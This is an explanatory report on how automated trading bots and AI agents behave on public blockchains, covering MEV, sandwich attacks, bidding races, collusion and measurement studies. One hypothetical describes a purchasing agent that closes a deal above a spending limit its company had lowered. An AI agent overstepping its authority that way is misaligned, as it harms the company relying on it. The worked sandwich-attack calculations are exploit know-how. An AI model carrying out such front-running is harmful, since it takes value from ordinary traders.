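# How autonomous AI agents behave in open markets that no central party polices

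## Markets without an enforcer, and how trading on a public blockchain works

Automated trading agents are programs that choose and carry out trades towards a goal, usually profit, without a person approving each step. Most work in markets that somebody runs, such as a stock exchange or a retail platform. Others work in open markets, where nobody has the job of keeping order and anyone can enter without permission, often under a false or disposable name.

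Public blockchains provide the longest record of how agents behave in markets that no central party polices. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each holding a copy and checking new entries. Ethereum, the blockchain whose trading researchers have studied most closely, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and run exactly as written. For years, bots have traded through these contracts and against one another, and every completed trade remains public.

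### What a central enforcer does

A central enforcer is a party that can admit, identify, stop or punish participants, or reverse their transactions. Markets differ in which of these powers exist, so it helps to consider each one separately.

| Function | Stock exchange | Online marketplace | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Firms apply for membership and the exchange may refuse | The operator opens accounts and may close them | Anyone who can generate a cryptographic key may trade |
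| Identity | The exchange knows its members, and brokers know their clients | The operator holds account and payment details | Addresses carry no names, and one person can hold thousands |
| Rules of conduct | Fixed order of execution, bans on abusive trading, trading halts | Terms of service | The software checks that a transaction is valid and ignores its purpose |
| Reversal | The exchange can cancel plainly mistaken trades | Refunds and a dispute process | None in the ordinary course |
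| Punishment | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Suspension, withheld payments | Validators can lose their deposits for a few specific offences; traders face nothing |

In traditional markets, central authorities enforce the order of trades, often first come, first served, according to *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. A blockchain has no single queue, because a decentralised network has no practical way to give each transaction a precise timestamp that is hard to fake. Whoever assembles the next batch of transactions therefore chooses their order, and can sell that choice.

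Front-running means acting on knowledge of someone's pending trade before that trade executes. Regulators can penalize it on conventional markets. In 2020 a US regulator fined the trading firm Citadel Securities $700,000 for trading ahead of its own clients. ESMA gives two grounds for treating front-running as unlawful in traditional finance, the use of non-public information and the breach of an intermediary's duty to its client. Neither ground fits blockchain trading well, even though the harm to the victim can be much the same. The pending trade is usually public, and the bot that exploits it owes its victim no duty.

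Mistakes also do more damage on a blockchain. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares a blockchain transaction with a call to an ordinary web service. A web service typically issues credentials with a limited scope, whereas anyone who holds a blockchain key controls the assets, and no bank can undo the payment.

Participants are still subject to the law. A court can punish a trader it can identify, and some companies can freeze the tokens they issue. But no party inside the market has the authority to do these things routinely.

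### Three tiers of deployment

Reports on AI governance have begun to sort markets by the same criterion. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government and dated August 2026, distinguish three tiers according to how much governance any two interacting agents are sure to share:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. An insurer's internal pipeline for processing claims is an example.
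- Federated governance: several organisations deploy agents under rules that they have agreed, or that a mediating party such as a marketplace has set. Each controls only its own agents.
- Open environments: no common authority exists. Agents meet counterparties that nobody vouches for, and any shared standards are voluntary.

The practical difference is who can act when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000. The company cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. In a shared marketplace, the company can use the dispute process, and a well-designed marketplace might also hold the deal open for a cooling-off period. If the agent had paid a stranger on a blockchain instead, the company could only have hoped that the stranger would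 return the money.

A public blockchain belongs in the third tier, although its users do share a set of rules that the software applies strictly. Those rules determine whether a transaction is valid but don't cover fair dealing, so one person can control a thousand addresses without breaking any of them.

The Australian report is an analytical framework based on published research and conversations with companies, and it covers only agents built on language models. It found that organisations seldom connect agents to one another by design, and its chapter on open environments describes what could happen. The tiers help identify who could respond to a failure, but they do not estimate how often failures occur.

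### Three kinds of automated trader

The word "agent" covers programs that work in very different ways, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the others.

Most blockchain trading programs are fixed-rule bots, which follow code that a person wrote in advance. A typical bot watches for a pattern, such as two exchanges quoting different prices for the same token, then calculates the most profitable trade and submits it, all in a fraction of a second. Such bots make up much of the traffic. In *Becoming Immutable*, Canidio and Pahari (2025) examined about eight minutes of Ethereum activity in December 2024 and found that two competing bots accounted for roughly a third of the transactions in their data. If a fixed-rule bot attacks another trader, somebody most likely programmed it to do so.

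An algorithm that learns by trial and error develops its strategy during training, and its designer may not have foreseen the result. The designer supplies a goal and a set of possible actions, such as a range of prices to charge. The program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the result. Economists have mainly studied these algorithms in simulated markets. One concern there is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

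A language-model agent uses a large language model, which can use tools, to make its decisions. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. A person can state the goal in ordinary language, and one agent can negotiate, search the web and sign a payment without separate code for each. The agent is less predictable than a bot because, as Algithami notes, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

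Language models are still too slow for the fastest contests. One way around this is to have the model write the bot. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents write and repair trading code offline, before any opportunity appears. One part of the bot gathers market data, another plans the trade, and a third tests the plan on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Only the finished code, which behaves the same way every time, would trade live. The researchers ran their bots on historical blocks from three blockchains and spent less than $60 in total on model use.

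This mixed case is hard to classify. In the market, the finished program acts as a fixed-rule bot, but its strategy may be one that no person devised. An observer who has only the public ledger cannot tell whether a person devised it.

### From wallet to block

Suppose a trader wants to buy ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, with 100,000 USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for one US dollar. The trader's wallet, an app that manages the private key, drafts and signs the transaction. The signature proves that somebody with the key approved the trade, but it does not reveal who.

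The transaction carries a two-part fee. The network calculates a base fee, which depends on how full the previous block was, and destroys it. The sender can add a priority fee, as the developer documentation of the wallet company MetaMask explains. This fee is a tip to the validator that improves the chance of quick inclusion. Bots that want an exact position in the block can also pay whoever assembles the block directly.

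Next the wallet sends the transaction to a computer on the network. According to Ethereum's guide, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, that computer checks the signature and confirms that the sender can pay, then adds the transaction to its list of pending ones and forwards it to other computers, which do the same. Together these lists form the mempool, the publicly visible queue, though arriving earlier doesn't entitle a transaction to go first.

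Searchers are traders whose bots look for maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever can add, leave out or reorder transactions in a block. The bots scan the mempool for pending trades that will move a price, then send builders bundles of transactions in a set order, with a payment attached. Competition drives up these payments. ESMA reports that searchers often hand over most of what they make, sometimes 90 per cent or more.

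Our trader can avoid the public mempool by using a private channel, which sends the order straight to one or more builders. Many people do this without knowing it, because the MetaMask wallet routes Ethereum transactions privately by default. But a builder who never receives an order cannot include it. Canidio and Pahari found that about 21 per cent of ordinary users' transactions appeared in some candidate blocks but not in the winning one, and so had to wait.

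A builder gathers public transactions, private orders and searchers' bundles, and arranges them into a block to earn the most in fees. Rival builders do the same, revising their blocks as prices move, and up to 5,000 candidate blocks may compete for a single place. Each builder sends its block with a bid to a relay, a go-between that keeps the contents hidden until the validator has committed to a block. The network picks a validator at random for each 12-second slot, and that validator normally signs the block with the highest bid.

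The same trade can turn out differently depending on which candidate block wins. Canidio and Pahari obtained 15,097 losing blocks from one relay and simulated them. Nearly 97 per cent of users' swaps would have gone through in every candidate that contained them. But for 7 per cent of swaps, at least a third of the simulated prices were more than 1 per cent away from that swap's average. The sample covers only eight minutes, so it cannot establish how common this is in general, but it does show that a trader may sign an order without knowing how much it will buy.

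This division of labour between builders and validators relies on an optional add-on called MEV-Boost and is not yet part of Ethereum's core rules. MEV-Boost helped produce more than 92.5 per cent of blocks as of December 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026). An upgrade called Glamsterdam would write the division into the protocol, which the Ethereum Foundation (2026) calls a major change to how blocks are built, proposed and validated. In late November, the upgrade was running on one public test network and scheduled for a second, but had no date for Ethereum itself, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

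Canidio and Pahari put the largest block builder's share at about half of all blocks and the top three's at more than 90 per cent, so a few firms have real power over which trades get in and in what order. That power differs from central enforcement because a builder that leaves out a trade cannot stop a rival from including it. A builder that turns away a lucrative but predatory bundle also makes a lower bid for the slot and risks losing it.

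### Why settlement is final

Once the validator publishes the block, other validators re-run its transactions and vote on it. Each validator has deposited at least 32 ETH, and the network can destroy some or all of that deposit, a penalty called slashing, if the validator proposes two blocks for the same slot or casts contradictory votes. Validators who fail to vote incur smaller penalties, and if the network goes too long without settling on a final record, it gradually drains the deposits of those who vote against the majority. These penalties protect the ledger, but they don't apply to a validator who fills a block with predatory trades.

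The trade becomes final after two rounds of voting in which validators with at least two-thirds of the deposited ether agree. Each round lasts 32 slots. Ben Edgington, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, puts the minimum wait at about 13 minutes and the average at 16. Before the trade is final, a powerful attacker could in theory reorganise the latest blocks. Once it is final, creating a conflicting history would cost the attackers at least a third of all deposited ether, almost 13 million ETH.

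The people who run the network can also reverse a transaction by agreeing to change their software. Edgington notes that they have never rewritten Ethereum's history in this way. They came closest in July 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the network adopted an update that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, but left the old blocks unchanged. Because this remedy needs most of a worldwide network to agree, it doesn't help someone who lost a few thousand dollars to a bot.

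### How the pool sets the price

Our trader's order has no human seller on the other side. It goes to an automated market maker (AMM), a smart contract that trades against a pool of two assets at a price set by formula. In the most common design, the contract keeps the product of its two reserves constant. If the pool holds x of the asset coming in and y of the asset going out, and a trader pays in q, the contract pays out just enough to make (x + q) × (y − payout) equal to x × y. Solving for the payout gives yq / (x + q). Most pools also charge a fee f, a fraction of the payment that does not count towards the exchange, which gives the version that Wen and colleagues use:

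payout = y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q)

If a pool holds 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH, the starting price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. At that price, 100,000 USDC would buy 50 ETH. With no fee, the formula gives 1,000 × 100,000 / 2,100,000, or about 47.62 ETH. The trader has paid an average of 2,100 USDC per ETH because the price rises as ETH leaves the pool. A 0.3 per cent fee would reduce the amount to about 47.48 ETH.

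The formula also makes the order of trades matter. If someone else spends 10,000 USDC in the same pool just before our trader, the same payment buys only 47.16 ETH. To guard against this, traders set a slippage tolerance, which limits how bad a price they will accept. If the price is worse than that, the trade cancels. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, state the tolerance as a fraction: at 1 per cent, the trade goes through only if it yields at least 99 per cent of what it would have yielded undisturbed. Here the minimum is 47.14 ETH, so the trade narrowly goes through. At 0.5 per cent, the minimum would be 47.38 ETH and the trade would cancel.

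A tight tolerance makes an order fail whenever the market moves a little, and the trader still pays the network fee if the failed order reaches a block. A loose tolerance makes failure less likely, but it lets the order go through at a worse price, and every bot watching the mempool can see how much worse. In this pool, a tolerance of 1 per cent lets a bot buy first with up to about 10,320 USDC without making the trader's order fail. Buying just before the victim and selling just after is called a sandwich attack.

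Bots can profit from a trade even if they don't interfere with it. After our trader's purchase, the pool holds 2,100,000 USDC and about 952.4 ETH, and its price for ETH has risen to 2,205 USDC. If ETH still sells for 2,000 USDC elsewhere, a bot can buy 47.62 ETH there for about 95,240 USDC and sell it to the pool for 100,000. Buying an asset where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive is called arbitrage, and it brings the pool's price back into line with other markets. The gain here is about 4,760 USDC before fees, and only one of the searchers who can see the opportunity will get it.

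## What theory predicts when traders race for the same profit

When a trade creates an opportunity for profit, several bots often see it at once, but only one can take it. The market's rule for choosing the winner largely determines how much of the profit that bot keeps and where the rest goes. A sandwich attack is a good first example because the size of the profit follows directly from the pool's formula.

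### A sandwich attack in numbers

In the pool described earlier, with 2,000,000 USDC, 1,000 ETH and no fee, a trader who spends 100,000 USDC gets 47.62 ETH if no other trade goes first. With a slippage tolerance of 2 per cent, the order still goes through as long as it yields at least 46.67 ETH.

The attacker wants to push the price right up to that limit without crossing it. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, derive the largest first purchase that leaves the victim's order valid. Here it is about 20,800 USDC, and the attack runs as follows:

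1. The attacker spends 20,800 USDC and receives 10.29 ETH.
2. The victim's order executes at the worse price and yields 46.67 ETH.
3. The attacker sells the 10.29 ETH back to the pool for about 22,900 USDC.

The attacker gains about 2,100 USDC. The victim receives 0.95 ETH less, worth about 1,905 USDC at the outside price of 2,000. The other 190 USDC or so comes from whichever bot does the arbitrage afterwards, since the gap between the pool price and the outside price is now slightly smaller. Heimbach and Wattenhofer prove that the attacker's profit cannot exceed the victim's loss, but they value the missing ETH at the pool's higher price just after the victim's purchase.

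A tighter tolerance shrinks the gain almost in proportion. At 1 per cent the attacker makes about 1,050 USDC, and at 0.5 per cent about 525. Pool fees matter less for a trade this large. A 0.3 per cent fee, which the attacker pays on both the purchase and the sale, cuts the gain at 2 per cent tolerance from 2,100 USDC to about 1,960. For small trades, though, the fee can make the attack unprofitable. *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on DEXes* (2023) proves that a sandwich is profitable only if the victim's trade exceeds a minimum size. In this pool, with the 0.3 per cent fee, that minimum is roughly 6,000 USDC.

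The attacker also pays a network fee on each of two transactions, and Heimbach and Wattenhofer use these fees to set a tolerance that deters attacks. If the network fee is $4 per swap, the attack costs at least $8, so no attacker can profit from a $1,000 trade with a tolerance below 0.8 per cent. They checked eight pools over 120,000 blocks from January 2021. For trades of up to $10,000, they could always find a tolerance tight enough to deter attackers and loose enough to keep the expected cost of failed orders low, but for trades of $100,000 they sometimes could not. Lower network fees make attacks cheaper, which narrows the range of tolerances that work.

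Two attackers cannot both use up the same tolerance, so they bid against each other for the position. If one offers the builder 1,000 of the 2,100 USDC, the other can offer 1,001, and so on until the winner keeps almost nothing, while the victim loses just as much as before.

### Who ends up with the prize

Competition in fees therefore moves profit from the bots to whoever orders the transactions, and how much moves depends on how many searchers find the opportunity. *Searcher Competition in Block Building* (2024) models n searchers who each find a given opportunity with probability p. If p is above log(n)/n, the validator almost certainly captures the whole value. With 100 searchers that threshold is about 4.6 per cent, or four or five finders on average, although the result strictly applies only to large numbers of searchers. If p is closer to 1/n, there is a fair chance that the searchers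 keep the whole value. Consistent with this, auction data showed that the validator's median profit was higher when more searchers bid to trade behind the same user.

In other markets, the first trader to arrive gets the profit. On layer-2 networks, which execute trades away from Ethereum and post the results to it in batches, random delays make arrival times hard to control, so a bot can improve its odds by sending the same trade many times. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this as a lottery in which a bot's chance of winning equals its share of all attempts.

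Suppose N bots compete for a prize V and each attempt costs C. A bot that sends k attempts against M from its rivals expects to make Vk/(k + M) − Ck. It keeps adding attempts until the next one would add no more to its expected winnings than it costs, which happens when VM/(k + M)² = C. If the bots are identical, M is (N − 1)k, and so

k = (N − 1)V / (N²C)

If five bots compete for a $10 prize and each attempt costs 1 cent, each bot sends 160 attempts. Together they send 800 and spend $8. Each bot spends $1.60 and wins $2 on average, for an average profit of 40 cents.

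The bots would do much better if each sent only one attempt, because they would have the same odds and spend 5 cents in total. But then any bot could raise its chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent by spending one more cent on a second attempt. When each bot sends 160 attempts, one more adds slightly less than a cent to its expected winnings, so no bot gains by sending it.

Making attempts cheaper does not reduce total spending, because the bots together spend V(N − 1)/N, which does not depend on C. At half a cent per attempt, five bots send 1,600 attempts and still spend $8. Total spending rises with the number of bots, from $5 with two to $9.90 with a hundred. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) assumes that anyone can enter and that bots keep adding attempts until the expected profit is zero. On an uncongested network, its formula gives 999 attempts for the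 same $10 prize, at a total cost of $9.99.

When a network is full, the attempts also crowd out ordinary users and raise their fees. Wang and colleagues report that such speculative transactions used more than half of the computing capacity on two layer-2 networks, Base and Optimism, in early 2025. Only 6 to 12 per cent of them led to a trade. Ethereum had a similar problem when its software ordered transactions with equal fees at random. Mazorra, Reynolds and Daza (2022), in *Price of MEV*, found a bot from that period whose attempts took up at least seven times as much block space as the arbitrage needed.

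Random ordering can therefore encourage spam even when it is meant to prevent front-running. *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026), a proposal that uses random ordering, would charge for failed attempts as well as successful ones. This charge limits how many attempts are worth making, but the bots in the lottery above already pay for every failed attempt and still spend $8.

Traders on conventional exchanges mostly buy speed instead, by placing servers beside the exchange's own and using private fibre or microwave links. Capponi and Zhu cite research that found such races about once a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index. The best-known analysis is *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), who trace these races to continuous trading, in which an exchange handles orders one at a time and even a tiny lead is worth paying for. They propose frequent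 batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and execute them together. Ethereum also groups trades into blocks, but it executes them one after another at different prices, so traders still compete for the earlier places.

The money ends up somewhere different in each kind of contest:

| How the market picks the winner | What five equal bots spend on a $10 prize | Where the money goes |
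|---|---|---|
| Highest sealed bid | Nearly $10, all from the winner | The validator |
| Random draw among attempts | $8, shared by all five | The network's operator, which also has to process 799 failed attempts |
| Fastest connection | $8, if each bot's odds equal its share of the spending | Suppliers of servers and links |

A bid simply transfers money. The fees on failed attempts are also largely transfers, and Capponi and Zhu count them as revenue for the platform. But failed transactions also use up capacity, and a speed race uses up equipment and engineers' time.

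### Flash Boys 2.0

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied a contest that combined bidding with speed. They also introduced the term MEV, then short for "miner extractable value". At the time, miners produced Ethereum's blocks by competing to solve a computational puzzle. A block took about 15 seconds on average but could arrive at any moment.

Miners usually ordered transactions by fee rate, highest first. A bot could replace its pending transaction with a copy that offered a higher rate, and its rivals could see the new bid and respond. The researchers called this a priority gas auction, after "gas", Ethereum's unit of computation. Bots bid in gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of gas.

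In one auction in November 2018, a trader had mistakenly offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. A bot could earn 0.79 ETH, or about $267, by buying the token from another trader and selling it to this one in a single transaction. Two bots opened with bids of about 25 gwei. Five seconds later they had reached 134 gwei, and the miner probably fixed the contents of the block around then. The bots could not detect this, so they kept bidding for almost nine more seconds and reached 8,856 gwei. At that rate the winning transaction would have cost about 1 ETH, more than it earned. The winner actually paid about $5. The loser's transaction also entered the block, but it failed and cost about $1.50.

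The bidding model has two players and a prize worth $1. It follows the real auction in four respects:

- The auction ends at a random moment, when the next block arrives.
- Each player sees the other's bids only after a delay.
- Each player must raise its own last bid by a minimum percentage, 12.5 per cent in the most common Ethereum software of the time, but can beat the rival's bid by any amount.
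- The loser pays part of its last bid.

Repeated bidding is worthwhile because the block that ends the auction arrives at a random time, so a low early bid may win. If both players knew when the block would arrive, they would wait until the last instant and each submit, in effect, a sealed bid for almost the full dollar.

Speed matters too, but a fast bot doesn't always do best by reacting to its rival. If it can place its next bid before the rival sees the last one, it can stay ahead throughout by raising on a fixed schedule, without looking at the rival's bids. Daian and colleagues found that bots got faster over time and raised their bids more often.

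### Cooperation without an agreement

Both players earn more if the bids rise slowly. Daian and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the players take turns and raise by the minimum each time. If one jumps ahead, the other immediately bids enough to wipe out the profit. Economists call this threat a grim trigger.

Cheating is profitable only if the block arrives before the rival can respond. With a response time of 0.1 seconds and an average block time of 15 seconds, the chance of that is about 0.7 per cent. A player that waits its turn will hold the top bid for roughly half of the remaining auction. With turns of 0.4 seconds, the average in the data, waiting is the better choice in every round. With turns of two seconds and a delay of three seconds, cheating becomes profitable at some point. Each player can foresee this and has a reason to cheat one round earlier, so they stop taking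 turns.

The researchers tracked real bots for nine months with six monitoring computers and recorded more than 700 million sightings of the bots' transactions. They focused on trades that were certain to bring in more than they spent in every token involved. Over time, the typical raise settled at 12.5 or 15 per cent. Across 138,948 such trades, the winning bot kept a median of 65 per cent of the revenue after fees. Most of these trades had only one bidder, but winners of contested auctions also kept most of the revenue on average.

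This is consistent with the cooperative equilibrium but does not prove it. Since 12.5 per cent was the smallest raise the software would pass on, a bot that only wanted to avoid overpaying would have chosen it too. Daian and colleagues say they did not observe perfect cooperation, and point out that bots in full agreement would not need to bid against each other in public. The paper's profit figures exclude server costs and failed attempts.

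Mazorra and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the equilibrium covers only two players, although one player on a blockchain can pose as two. If three addresses take turns and one person controls two of them, that person gets two turns out of three. Mazorra and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, under which an arrangement counts as stable only if nobody gains by splitting into several identities. They expect some cooperative strategy to pass it but leave the proof for later work.

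Daian and colleagues also predicted that sealed bids would become the norm on proof-of-stake blockchains, where validators replace miners and blocks arrive on a predictable schedule. Searchers on Ethereum now bid mostly in private. They often give up 90 per cent or more of the profit, according to ESMA, whereas the typical bot in 2018 gave up about 35 per cent. Theory predicts such a rise when bids become sealed, although the two figures cover different trades as well as different years.

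### When rivals can keep prices high

Sellers that meet repeatedly face a similar choice between cooperating and cheating. Suppose n identical sellers set prices and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, each earns π/n per period, an equal share of the total profit π. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

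The choice turns on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a dollar due next period. It falls if people are impatient or if the market might close. Cooperation is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth π. Cooperation therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5, five need 0.8, and a hundred need 0.99. For bots that can change prices every few seconds, a dollar next period is worth almost exactly a dollar now, so δ is very close to 1. On this measure alone, fast automated markets are well suited to collusion.

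Free entry makes collusion harder to sustain. If the sellers let newcomers join, n rises and each share shrinks. If they do not, a newcomer can undercut them. If this happens with probability e in each period and ends the profits for good, the condition for collusion becomes δ(1 − e) ≥ 1 − 1/n, so five very patient sellers can tolerate a chance of about 20 per cent per period. Entry may therefore allow collusion to start but end it early. Entrants can arrive quickly. In August 2017, Daian and colleagues published a report on arbitrage profits and tested their own bot, which succeeded in 58 per cent of its attempts. Other bots soon outcompeted it, and most of the profitable bots in their later data appeared shortly after the report.

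When sellers are anonymous, the threat of a general price war still deters cheating by those who intend to stay, because a price war hurts a cheater under any name. But the group cannot exclude a cheater or check how many members it really has. If five sellers split the market equally, one that poses as two gets a third of it instead of a fifth. The others can do the same, and the apparent number of sellers grows.

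Hidden actions delay the punishment. If the others take T periods to notice a secret price cut, the cheater collects π in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five sellers that take ten periods to notice need a discount factor of at least about 0.98. If they never notice, no amount of patience is enough. On public blockchains, completed trades are visible within seconds, which makes undercutting easy to spot, but private channels hide losing bids, and addresses do not reveal who made an offer.

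Even when the condition holds, charging the competitive price is still an equilibrium, and the mathematics cannot determine which equilibrium sellers will reach. Researchers study that question directly in pricing experiments.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real bots vary in ability, and Daian and colleagues found that a single bot often took most of the profit for months at a time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searchers with better infrastructure or strategies may keep a profit even when anyone can enter. The prediction that competition leaves no profit therefore describes the average newcomer fairly well, but not the market leader.

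Bots also value the same opportunity differently. Each has its own view of pending trades and its own software for finding profits, so some miss an opportunity and others overvalue it. The sandwich calculation assumes that the attacker has unlimited funds and guaranteed places before and after the victim's trade, and that the pool applies one formula at every price. Wen and colleagues explain that many newer pools concentrate their reserves in separate price ranges, so an attacker has to recalculate each time a trade crosses from one range into the next.

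Equilibrium models also assume that every player responds as well as it can to the others. Fixed-rule bots cannot adapt on their own, and Daian and colleagues saw once-dominant bots drop out after their strategies became outdated. The models describe where a contest settles better than they describe its first weeks.

### When the prize exceeds the block reward

A large enough profit gives the people who produce blocks a reason to rewrite the ledger rather than just collect bids. Daian and colleagues describe two ways they could do this.

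In an undercutting attack, a miner ignores a rival's valuable new block and produces a replacement that takes the profit. The miner leaves some fees unclaimed so that other miners gain by building on the replacement. The fixed reward for each block usually makes the attack unattractive, because honest mining pays about as well. But in one block from early 2019, a bot made almost 101.6 ETH from an exchange's pricing error, while the miner's block reward was 3 ETH and the ordinary fees came to 0.022 ETH.

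In a time-bandit attack, a miner rewrites past parts of the ledger to profit from trades that have already happened. Suppose a token has risen from $1 to $3 within a day, during which people traded $1 million of it. A miner who rewrote that day could take the buyer's side of every trade and gain $2 million. Daian and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.78 million for renting a majority of Ethereum's mining power for 24 hours, which would leave a profit of about $220,000. This profit depends on the attacker being able to rent that much power at the advertised price and still sell the tokens at $3 after visibly rewriting the ledger.

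Prizes on this scale were rare. Daian and colleagues found guaranteed arbitrage in about 3.6 per cent of the blocks they examined, and in 12,002 blocks it made up more than half of what they estimated a miner could take. They saw no sign that bots were colluding with miners. But an attacker needs only one exceptional block, so the average is a poor measure of the danger.

Ethereum's move to proof of stake removed the option of renting mining power and made final blocks very costly to rewrite. Blocks that are not yet final remain exposed. As Daian and colleagues warned in 2019, the next block producer could replace the latest block and replay its transactions in a more profitable order. In 2026, Wen and colleagues still listed such reorganisations among the risks of MEV.

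## How much automated traders extract on public blockchains, and from whom

Every completed blockchain trade stays on the public ledger, so researchers can measure what bots earn and compare it with what theory predicts. But the ledger does not label attacks, so researchers have to identify extraction from the pattern of purchases and sales. Their totals depend heavily on how strictly they define that pattern.

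### How researchers detect extraction

A sandwich attack leaves the clearest pattern. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, in which three consecutive transactions in one Ethereum block traded a token called RATO:

| Position in block | Trade |
|---|---|
| 10 | A bot pays 1.587 ETH for 319.5 million RATO |
| 11 | Another trader pays 0.83 ETH for 157.4 million RATO |
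| 12 | The bot sells its 319.5 million RATO for 1.642 ETH |

The bot gained about 0.055 ETH, or roughly $130 before fees. Without the bot, the other trader would have received 167.1 million RATO, about 6 per cent more.

Researchers detect sandwich attacks by looking for a trader who bought and then sold about the same number of tokens, with another person's purchase in between. Torres, Camino and State (2021), in *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest*, searched Ethereum for cases where all three trades fell in the same block, the two token amounts differed by at most 1 per cent, and the first purchase offered a higher fee than the victim's. Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, accepted differences of up to 10 per cent, but only if the attacker's two trades came from the same address or went to the same contract. The amounts matched exactly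 in about 80 per cent of the sandwiches they found.

Neither search could find attacks that span several blocks, and some attackers now deliberately break up the pattern. On Solana, another large public blockchain, some attackers buy with one account and sell from another, or sell in several smaller lots. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore also search neighbouring blocks and link trades that an attacker has split.

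A wider search also picks up more innocent trades. A firm that buys and sells the same token all day will sometimes trade on either side of a stranger's purchase by chance. To exclude such firms, Heimbach and colleagues count a bot only if it made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60 per cent of them were profitable, and sandwiches make up at least a quarter of its trades. Raising the last threshold from a quarter to a third would cut their count of sandwiches on publicly visible Ethereum orders from 1.79 million to 0.76 million, mainly because one bot with 985,291 of them would drop out.

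Some attacks span two blockchains. When a trade starts on one chain and finishes on another, the first half can reveal the second half before it reaches the other chain's mempool. Only 1.4 per cent of the attacks on such trades that *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) identified fell within a single block, so the usual detection rules, which look for attacks within one block, would have missed nearly all of them.

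Arbitrage between blockchain exchanges is easier to recognise because a bot normally does it as a loop of swaps in one transaction. It might swap ETH for one token, that token for another, and the second token back into ETH, ending with more ETH than it started with. Qin and colleagues looked for transactions with at least two swaps, in which each swap after the first spent no more than the previous one had produced and the last returned to the original asset.

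When a bot profits from arbitrage by buying on a blockchain and selling on a centralised exchange such as Binance, only the blockchain trade is public. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identify these trades by looking for ones that were submitted privately, were the first in their direction in a pool in that block, and exchanged two tokens listed on a major centralised exchange.

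They then estimate the hidden half. For each searcher, they calculate what its trades would have earned at Binance prices at half-second intervals, from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after. They assume the searcher sold when its median return peaked, which was half a second after the scheduled time for one leading firm and a second and a half after for another. This method ignores the effect of the searcher's own sale on the exchange price, so it overstates the revenue of the trades it covers. It also leaves out any trade that doesn't fit the profile.

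Liquidations are the easiest to identify. On a lending platform, borrowers deposit collateral worth more than the loan, such as 150 per cent of it. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The lending contract records each liquidation as it happens, so Qin and colleagues could collect the records from three large platforms. They left out other lenders, including those that sell collateral by auction.

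Copying is the hardest kind of attack to establish. A bot sees a pending transaction that will earn money, replaces the sender's address with its own, and submits the copy with a higher fee. Torres and colleagues searched for pairs of transactions in which the earlier one contained nearly all of the later one's data. They then re-ran each pair in both orders and kept those in which the order changed how the transactions ran. They could find only copies that appeared within 100 blocks of the original and went through a bot's own contract. A copy sent directly looks just like an independent attempt by someone else. They deliberately made all their rules strict, and they found no false positives when they checked 100 cases of each kind of attack by hand.

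### From $18 million to hundreds of millions

The main studies cover different activities over different periods:

| Study | Chain and period | What the researchers counted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Ethereum, July 2015 to November 2020 | 196,691 sandwiches, 2,983 copied transactions and 50 attacks that filled up blocks | $18.4 million |
| Qin and colleagues | Ethereum, December 2018 to August 2021 | 750,529 sandwiches | $174.3 million |
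| Qin and colleagues | Same | 1,151,448 arbitrages | $277.0 million |
| Qin and colleagues | Ethereum, up to August 2021 | 31,057 liquidations | $89.2 million |
| Wu and colleagues | Ethereum and centralised exchanges, August 2023 to March 2025 | 7.2 million arbitrages | $233.8 million before payments to builders |
| Heimbach and colleagues | Solana, July 2023 to June 2026 | 28.0 million sandwiches | $383.4 million before fees |
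| Heimbach and colleagues | Ethereum, same period, private orders only | 30,607 sandwiches | $0.6 million before fees |

These totals cannot be added together, because the first two studies overlap by almost two years and the studies use different rules, but they show how quickly the business grew. Sandwich attacks on the exchange Bancor began in February 2018, three months after it opened. They also took three months to begin on the first version of Uniswap, now one of the largest exchanges, but only two weeks on the second version and five days on SushiSwap, which reused Uniswap's code.

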